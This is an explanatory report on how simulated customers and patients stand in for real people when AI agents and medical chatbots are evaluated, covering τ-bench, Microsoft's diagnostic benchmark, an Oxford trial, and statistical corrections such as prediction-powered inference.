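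In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues gave 100 personas an age and sex and ran each 30 times with an agent that praised a book or film and with one that criticised it. Most of the models drifted substantially, though two of the smaller ones barely drifted in the film test. Adding region, income, education and marital status did not reliably reduce the drift, and in a related survey experiment it increased the drift in several models. Adding details chosen for their relevance to the question usually reduced it, and as these were added, the estimated effect of the agent changed and then stabilised. This is good evidence that drift had distorted the first estimates. Lin and colleagues did not run the same comparisons with people, so it is unknown how far the corrected estimates are from the truth.

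A τ-bench customer probably has less room to drift. The instructions fix what Mei Davis wants, and the score depends on the database and two sums of money, not on her satisfaction. But they don't fix her patience, and a customer who becomes more patient with one agent than with another would still bias the comparison.

### What simulators do well

In 2024, a τ-bench shop conversation cost Yao and colleagues about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. Human participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A developer who changes an agent every day cannot recruit hundreds of people each time, and an early version might mishandle a real customer's order.

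Simulated customers also allow a measurement that would be nearly impossible with people. Yao and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent handles the same request correctly every time. If it succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts has a 3 in 10 chance of succeeding twice running. GPT-4o handled 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% eight times in a row. A person who made the same request eight times would learn what to say, while a simulated customer starts afresh.

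Broad comparisons may hold even when simulated people behave quite unrealistically, as with the simulated man who walked too fast but still showed which robot controller was better. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model wrote messages about three times as long as real users' messages. Yet when it judged search results, it ranked the competing systems in almost the same order as official assessors did, and the rank correlation reached 0.91, where 1 means the same order. Judging results is easier than playing a customer, though, because the judge's replies don't affect what happens next.

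The biggest gap in the evidence on customer-service agents is whether simulated customers would pick the better of two agents. Both studies that put people into τ-bench used a single agent, so neither can show this. Measures of realism may not settle it either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing measures detected them. Of four earlier sets of measures, none detected more than six faults, and the set adapted from the Carnegie Mellon study detected none. All four missed the favouritism, which changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own new measures detected all ten faults, but they had planted those faults themselves. In their tests, the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that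 behaved most like real users. Their tasks, however, were mostly building apps, games and documents, not customer service.

The Carnegie Mellon team proposes that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain with people and report whether the ranking stays the same. To catch a gap like the one between the two American dialect groups, developers would also have to recruit enough people from each group to score it separately.

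## Simulated patients and average users in tests of medical chatbots

A simulated patient for a medical chatbot works much like a simulated customer, but its answers come from a medical case history. Unlike the virtual patients in insulin research, it has no simulated physiology.

### A patient who knows the whole case

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations. The doctor or AI system under test reads a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and gives out a finding only when asked for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Another model compares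 the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if any difference would hardly change the patient's treatment.

Sometimes a player orders a test that the real patient never had. The Gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis, so Nori and colleagues had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians then checked 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

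Microsoft also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. The company published new results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, while physicians were correct on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

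The added emergency cases are important because the journal picks hard, instructive cases, and in 2025 Nori and colleagues did not know whether their results would carry over to everyday illness. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the new cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of American emergency visits. The comparison on the journal cases is less fair to doctors because those tested were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists.

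The benchmark tests well whether a system asks useful questions, orders sensible tests and draws the right conclusion from accurate replies, but it doesn't measure whether patients get better. None of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

The default subject here is a patient who forgets nothing, understands every question and answers in clinical language. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests, the Gatekeeper confirmed it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795. The same underlying model without the panel suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. A real patient might have denied drinking hand sanitiser.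 A blood test could still have revealed it if MAI-DxO had ordered one despite the denial.

Nori and colleagues chose this default deliberately. They describe the Gatekeeper as an oracle about the patient and focus on accuracy and cost, leaving out qualities such as empathy. The choice may still affect the comparison with doctors, because they learn to get a history from frightened, confused or embarrassed patients, and that skill doesn't help them when every answer is complete.

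AI systems also diagnose well from real hospital records, so their success does not depend on the Gatekeeper's invented findings. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that tested an OpenAI model on past emergency cases, at three moments between arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But the model worked from medical profiles and patient histories, so it didn't have to get the information from patients.

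### Members of the public with a chatbot

Someone at home with a bad headache has to describe it without help from a nurse or a case file. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this in a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on which of five options was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered.

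In the trial, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults living in the United Kingdom to four groups, each with a mix of people similar to the national population. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Most people completed two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

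Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table compares these results with what the models told participants:

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

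Participants who used a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If model users identified a relevant condition in a third of cases, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

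On average, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenario directly, but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations. Participants included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The problem must therefore have been in the conversations, with the larger drop occurring between what the models mentioned and what the participants answered.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which limited how the model could respond.

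The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

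Microsoft's benchmark could not have revealed either kind of loss. The Gatekeeper fully answers any specific question. The score depends only on the system's diagnosis, so no patient has to understand the diagnosis or decide what to do about it.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since Llama 3 already found a relevant condition 99% of the time on its own. A model that asks better questions and gives a clear recommendation might help a lot. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models will do better with real users or only widen the gap between how well they perform alone and how well people do with them.

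### Language models in place of the participants

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. They gave a language model a scenario and the same two tasks, and told it to get help from one of the three chatbots. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations.

The simulated patients did much better than people. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. When the models read the scenarios themselves, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, so adding a simulated patient made that part of the test hardly any harder. The over-cooperative simulated customers in τ-bench also made an agent's job easier.

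A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which situations are hardest. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot, relating people's accuracy on each scenario to the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people do too, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated results don't help predict the human ones.

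| Chatbot | Slope, course of action | Slope, relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients did not predict how well people named conditions, and only weakly predicted how well people chose what to do. The slopes of the lines fitted to human and simulated results slightly understate the second relationship. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong, while people's results varied, and a line fitted to such extreme values will usually be shallow. With GPT-4o, a slope of 0.33 still means that people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios that every simulated patient got right than on those that every one got wrong.

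Each line depends on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. With Command R+, the slope for conditions could be as high as 0.5. The experiment is strong evidence that these simulated patients overstated how well people would do, but weaker evidence that the simulated patients could never identify which scenarios were harder.

Standard exam questions were not a better guide. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Most of the models' scores were above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

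The human participants were also stand-ins, with no symptoms and a description written by doctors that they could reread. A person with a real headache knows how it feels but may be in too much pain to describe it well, and has far more reason to take the advice seriously. Real patients could therefore do better or worse with a chatbot than the participants did.

### The average user in safety scoring

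A realistic patient doesn't help much if the grader scores the advice as if it were for someone else. *Safe for Whom?* found that evaluators missed risks when they didn't know the user's circumstances, and it measured the size of this effect.

The researchers used posts on Reddit to produce 24 questions about health and 24 about personal finance that anyone might ask. They recruited professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The final set had 72 profiles, each with 14 facts about the person. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

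GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the client profiles. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The answers averaged about 5 (safe) for a generic user and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower on health advice and only slightly lower on financial advice. For those with low vulnerability, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

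The generic user therefore resembled someone with few problems. A safety test that rates answers for this user will be about right, or slightly too strict, for people with few problems, but too lenient for the people bad advice could hurt most.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The results for clients with low vulnerability show that adding a profile did not by itself lower the score. But o3 could still have been too cautious about the most vulnerable clients, marking down even good advice because their profiles described difficult lives. Only ratings by doctors and financial advisers could settle whether it was.

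People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, and the chatbot can then adapt its answer. To test how much this helps, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. They chose the facts in two ways. For each theme, such as managing debt, 100 regular users of language models ranked the 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked them by how much they mattered for safe advice. The two top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

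The extra facts raised the scores of answers for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The choice of ranking made no significant difference. People's poor judgement about what to mention was therefore not the main problem, at least going by what they said they would mention. But many of the Oxford participants left out important symptoms, so real users may disclose less than they expect to.

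Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so the chatbot had no chance to ask questions. A doctor who knew only five facts about a patient would probably ask for more. A fairer test would give a simulated user the full profile to use during a conversation, and give the grader the same profile afterwards.

### Literacy, language and age

*Safe for Whom?* included difficulty with technology among the factors that could make a client vulnerable, but this difficulty did not affect how the client wrote. A language model turned the facts about the client into clear sentences and added them to a clear question. The study could therefore measure the risk of giving standard advice to someone with little education or poor health, but not the risk that the chatbot would misunderstand that person.

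A developer can tell a simulated patient to use everyday words, write in a second language or be vague about when a pain began, but knowing whether the result resembles a real patient is harder. Similar instructions made some simulated customers more realistic and others less so, and an instruction to play an 80-year-old could easily produce a caricature. To check, the developer would have to compare each kind of simulated patient with real people of that kind.

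Before the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, medical knowledge and experience with language models. A developer who had such answers alongside the participants' conversations could check whether simulated patients with little schooling leave out the same symptoms as real participants with little schooling. The trial required everyone to speak English, so it could not show how well a chatbot works for patients who don't.

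### When a simulated patient is enough

It makes sense to begin with simulated patients, because it would be unethical to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice by trying it on people with suspected brain haemorrhages. Even Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend moving to more realistic trials only once models succeed with these. Simulations are also quick and cheap. In 2025, running the model behind MAI-DxO cost about 15 cents per case, while the physicians in the study spent almost 12 minutes on each one.

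A simulated patient can also reveal gross failures. The average was 57.3%, and 26 of the 30 combinations were entirely right or entirely wrong, so in at least ten combinations every simulated patient chose the wrong course of action. That result would have shown a developer that the chatbots were not ready, without involving the public. If a chatbot fails with an unusually clear and cooperative patient, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a confused one, but success with the cooperative patient is much weaker evidence of how it would do with a confused one.

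Cost is a weaker reason for testing only on simulated patients. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. Doctors also had to write the scenarios and researchers had to run the trial, but the full cost would still be small for a company about to offer medical advice to millions of people. The ethical objection is also weaker for this kind of trial, because the participants weren't ill. The time a trial takes is a stronger objection, as it is for customer-service agents, but a developer could still test routine changes on simulated patients and recruit people before a release.

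Researchers can test a chatbot with real patients without letting it decide their treatment. In a study Microsoft plans at Beth Israel Deaconess, patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent evaluations, EconoTimes reports. The patients will describe their symptoms in their own words, and may forget or hide things that the Gatekeeper would have supplied. The study should show how much of the system's accuracy depends on complete answers. Because it compares assessments, it won't show whether someone alone at home would understand and follow the system's advice.

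## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a hidden gap can be measured

In each of the seven cases, someone tested a system on a convenient stand-in for a person. The table shows whether that default entered through the *dynamics* (how the simulated person responds), the *objective* (what counts as good for that person) or the *pass mark*.

| Case | Default subject | Where it entered | What it hid | What revealed it | What changed |
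|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | Young Western man of 70 kg | Dynamics, objective | Higher cancer risk for women and especially young children | Studies of atomic-bomb survivors | Bodies of both sexes and six ages; risk weights still averaged |
| Crash testing | Average man; scaled-down small woman | Dynamics, pass mark | Women's higher odds of moderate injury | Records of real crashes | New small female dummy, not yet in US rules |
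| Automated driving | Adult mannequin in dark clothes; attentive driver | Sensor input, pass mark | Failures with reflective clothing; possible lack of caution before a conflict | Track tests in other clothes; a collision near a school | Very little so far |
| Insulin controllers | Virtual patients adapted from healthy adults | Dynamics, objective, pass mark | Low glucose; changes during the day | Comparison with clinical data | Fixes in 2013 and 2017, missing from the free copy |
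| Assistive robots | Average-size man and woman who hold still | Dynamics | Failures with other heights and postures | Eight people in virtual reality | More varied simulated bodies |
| AI agents | Polite, cooperative customer | Dynamics | Lower success with people, especially speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | People playing the same customers | Fuller personas; simulators trained on real conversations |
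| Medical chatbots | Patient who answers fully; generic user in safety scoring | Dynamics, pass mark | Symptoms people leave out; risks to vulnerable users | A randomised trial; grading with user profiles | No standard replacement; a study with patients planned |

The mannequin's clothes don't fit any of the three places, because they affect what the car's sensors pick up, whatever the pedestrian does.

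Most of the revisions changed the dynamics. Radiation physicists have rebuilt the reference body several times but still average cancer risk over both sexes. The insulin simulator's developers improved its physiology, but researchers kept scoring controllers by the standard glucose range. It is probably easier to agree on a better body than on a better objective, because researchers can measure the mass of a liver but not how much a patient should give up for a safer treatment.

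Some defaults did little harm because their differences from many real people hardly affected the result. Examples include the older radiation phantoms for most exposures, the able-bodied walking speed in braking tests, and the healthy people on whom the virtual adults with diabetes were based.

### Narrow subjects and unrealistic ones

The 70-kilogram man and the pedestrian in a black top are realistic, but they represent too narrow a range of people. The customer who is always polite and the patient who gives a complete answer to every question resemble hardly anyone. Some stand-ins have both faults. The small female crash dummy, for example, represents women of an unusual size, and its pelvis is a scaled-down version of a man's.

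The strength of the evidence also varies. Researchers measured the gaps for customers, chatbot patients and assistive robots using real people. But the insulin controllers' drop in performance with new patients was found only in simulation, and the lower safety scores for vulnerable users come only from a language model's ratings.

Revising a default human subject can take anywhere from a day to decades. ICRP published Reference Man in 1975 and replaced it with a family of reference people in 2002. A developer can replace a simulated customer by typing the name of another language model. But old defaults remain in copies of software, and the free insulin simulator still has the 2008 patients.

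### Whether a written subject is easier to challenge

When a standard gives a person's height, weight or walking speed, critics can dispute a specific number. Asian governments could see that ICRP's reference man was much heavier than most of their citizens. AARP could ask NHTSA whether 5 kilometres an hour was slow enough, and NHTSA gave its reasons for keeping that speed.

Criticism did not always lead to quick changes. The chest jackets on the small female dummy did not match their official specification for 25 years, although anyone could have compared the two. US law fixes the colours of the mannequin's clothes, so NHTSA would have to amend the rule to add a reflective jacket. ICRP's averaged tissue weights have been public for decades and are still in use.

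Researchers found the gap sooner for the simulated customer, whose behavior isn't written down, than for the mannequin. τ-bench came out in 2024, and by January 2026 Seshadri and colleagues had compared its simulated customers with over 300 people. But they needed an experiment to learn how those customers behaved, whereas a reader can look up a mannequin's walking speed in minutes.

A written subject is therefore easier to criticise, though it may be harder to replace than an unwritten one that somebody has noticed. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of writing the subject down from other causes. Most of the written subjects here belong to regulators and standards bodies, which consult widely before changing anything, and some are expensive physical objects. A software team could write down who its simulated customer is and still change that customer the next day.

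### Correcting a simulated result with human data

Researchers often show that simulated people behave like real ones in one study, then use the simulated people alone in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match in the first study can't rule out systematic errors in the next. In one comparison it discusses, covering 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulator that found an effect everywhere would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

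For conclusions that need statistical guarantees, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated results with human data. One way to do this is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions in general. The tester runs a large set of tasks in simulation, and a smaller random sample both in simulation and with people. The estimate of real performance is

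S_large + (H − S_paired),

where S_large is the average simulated result on the large set, H is the average result with people on the smaller sample, and S_paired is the average simulated result on that same sample. The part in brackets is the average human-minus-simulated difference, which corrects the simulator's error.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 75% of 2,000 simulated conversations. On another 200 tasks, it succeeds 62% of the time with people and 74% in simulation. Its estimated success rate with people is therefore 75 + (62 − 74) = 63%. This is one point above the measured 62% because the agent's simulated success rate was one point lower on the 200 tasks than in the 2,000 conversations.

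The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. For 95% confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(V_d / n + V_s / N),

where V_d is the variance of the differences across the n paired tasks, and V_s is the variance of the simulated results across the N tasks in the large set. If the human and simulated results agree on 80% of the paired tasks, the margin is 6.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the 200 human results alone. If they agree on only 60%, it grows to 8.8, and the tester would have done better to ignore the simulator.

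Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a refinement that avoids this. It gives the simulated results a weight, λ:

H + λ × (S_large − S_paired).

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human results, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. Choosing λ from the data gives an estimate that is essentially never worse than one from people alone. With 80% agreement, the best λ in the example is about 0.57, which reduces the margin to 5.6 points. Reaching that margin without a simulator would take about 280 human conversations instead of 200.

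The saving was similar in a test with real robots. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreated real set-ups in simulation and ran a random sample of them on the hardware too. They needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials for similar precision, though they give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their robots handled objects, whose behaviour may be easier to predict than people's.

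The correction removes a simulator's average error, so what matters most is whether the simulator predicts which tasks will go badly with people.

### When the correction can fail

The tester has to choose the paired tasks at random and recruit participants who resemble the system's real users. If each participant does four tasks, the 200 conversations come from only 50 people, so the true margin is probably wider than the formula gives. Developers should also avoid tuning the simulator on the human conversations they use for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes errors look too small and the margin too narrow.

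The correction can't fix a bad pass mark, because the conversations with people are scored against the same one. The method also requires a test that people can safely take, which rules out car crashes and many insulin experiments.

A developer who compares two systems needs a separate correction for each, because the simulated people may favour one of them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) gives the example of algorithms that infer how a user likes text to be written. The simulated participants had exaggerated preferences, which were easy to infer. The researchers concluded that the algorithms gave no benefit with real participants.

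Pairing real people with simulated ones can also help locate the error. In *PRISM-X* (2026), GPT-4o simulated a twin of each human participant, using the person's demographics and stated values. One version of the twin read the person's conversations with four chatbots and ranked the chatbots. Another held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. If only the second version's ranking differed from the person's, the error would probably come from how the twin talks rather than how it judges.

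### A separate correction for each group

A correction averaged over everyone can be wrong for every group. Suppose 150 of the 200 human conversations in the example come from group A and 50 from group B, and the simulated success rate is 75% for both. The agent does 6 points worse with group A than in simulation, and 30 points worse with group B. The average difference is still −12 points, so the single estimate is still 63%. Separate corrections give 69% for group A and 45% for group B.

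Seshadri and colleagues' figures show the same problem on a smaller scale. A single correction of −4.8 points for all their American participants would leave the estimate 5.4 points too low for speakers of Standard American English and 5.8 points too high for AAVE speakers.

Correcting each group separately leaves less data for each correction. If the human and simulated results disagree on 36% of group B's tasks, the margin for that group is about 15 points, so the true success rate could be from 30% to 60%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many conversations. Seshadri and colleagues' oldest AAVE group had 22 people, who provided at most 88 conversations. Even if each conversation counted as independent, that group's margin would be about 10 points.

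*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes how to choose a different λ for each group before combining the results, so a tester can rely on the simulator for groups it predicts well and largely ignore it for the others. But this method can't replace missing participants. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), when predictions carry no information, a tester needs as many human results as without them. The simulator therefore saves the least human testing for the groups it predicts worst, which may also be the hardest to recruit.

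### The FDA's context of use

Medical regulators already have a procedure for deciding how far to trust a simulation. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models built from physical or biological equations. As the FDA's webinar of the same title (2024) explains, a manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer, then the *context of use*, which is the model's role and scope in answering it. The manufacturer then assesses the risk of a wrong decision, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how badly an error could hurt someone, and must provide stronger evidence when that risk is higher.

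The same 300 virtual diabetes patients could be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. If a developer uses them to discard bad insulin controllers before a human trial, the trial can still catch dangerous ones that the simulator missed. If they are the only evidence that a controller is safe, an error in the simulator could expose patients to a dangerous controller. The researchers who cited the FDA's approval when they tested a controller on the free copy in effect applied that approval to a different program and context of use.

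A manufacturer can support a model by comparing its simulated patients, as a group, with real ones. According to RegDesk, a regulatory-software company, the FDA recommends describing and comparing the demographics, anatomy and illnesses of three groups: the people whose data went into the model, the people whose data was used to check it, and the intended patients. These comparisons would expose many narrow defaults, but the guidance is not binding.

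Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, add that simulated patients commonly vary less than real ones. They suggest that a simulation with the right average but too little variation might be good enough to help design a trial but not to replace it. Too much variation can be acceptable in a safety test, because a device that works for both the real extremes and some impossible patients has passed a harder test.

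They also warn that matching group averages can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that their ordinary simulated users of AI agents talked for longer than people did, so a faulty version that stopped too early could score as more realistic. Checking subgroups would help reveal errors that cancel out in the average. *Assessing the importance of sex and disease-specific anatomy* includes such checks among the options for virtual heart patients.

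### What AI evaluation guidance requires

The main guidance on AI evaluation from 2025 and 2026 does not oblige testers to describe their simulated people. The fullest international document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that tests of customer-facing applications approximate real use, including the style of interaction. It also recommends that evaluators record details such as the model version and settings, but not who the simulated users are. Tests of AI agents, where simulated users are common, are outside its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It suggests prediction-powered inference, but only for language models that grade answers.

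The International Network also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results carry over to real conditions. This would be hard to demonstrate for a test with simulated users without describing those users, though the Code does not explicitly require a description.

The US standards institute NIST covers agents in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026, but adoption is voluntary. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft that helps organisations build their own tests. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposes extending the idea of context of use to AI models that support decisions about medicines.

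Researchers have proposed standards of their own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) contains a checklist covering whether tasks test the intended ability, whether the scoring is correct and how developers report results. Seshadri and colleagues note that the paper does not consider whether simulated users are valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats that question as a separate problem. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) links each margin of error to the comparison behind it and interprets the margin only within the simulation. This precaution is useful because simulating 10,000 more customers will shrink the margin even if none of them behaves like a person.

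A useful description of simulated users could fit in a paragraph. A hypothetical report might name the language model that played the customers, give its instructions, and state that it represented American adults writing standard English. It could add that the developer used the test only to compare versions of an agent before release, and that the simulated success rate was 12 points higher than the rate in 200 conversations with real people.

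### The costs of more subjects

Human comparisons take more participants and time as the number of groups grows. At the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' study, 200 conversations would take 50 participants about 30 hours in total. Covering every combination of three age groups, two dialects and both sexes would mean 12 groups and 600 participants. A developer could start with groups that are large, that the simulator probably represents badly, or that a failure would hurt most. Hullman and colleagues describe using simulated people to choose which human studies to run, which could narrow the list further. But if the simulator doesn't reproduce a group's difficulties, its results may not show that the group needs a human study.

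Simulated people cost less to add, but giving them a demographic label can produce a stereotype. Seshadri and colleagues report that earlier attempts to make language models more inclusive with such personas had mixed results and often relied on harmful stereotypes. *Back in Style* (2026) proposes specifying a persona by measurable habits, such as how often it hedges, uses filler words or adds emoji. On those habits, models followed their personas more faithfully than they did with descriptive instructions, and for most of the models tested, the personas were easier to tell apart. Following a specification doesn't guarantee realism, though. Someone still has to measure how real people write, and a group's average habits could become another default.

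Changing the simulated subject also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If a developer changes the agent and the simulated customer together, nobody can tell which change raised the score. The developer can avoid this by running the same agent with both the old and the new customer before retiring the old one, much as ICRP's task group compared doses from the old and new phantoms.
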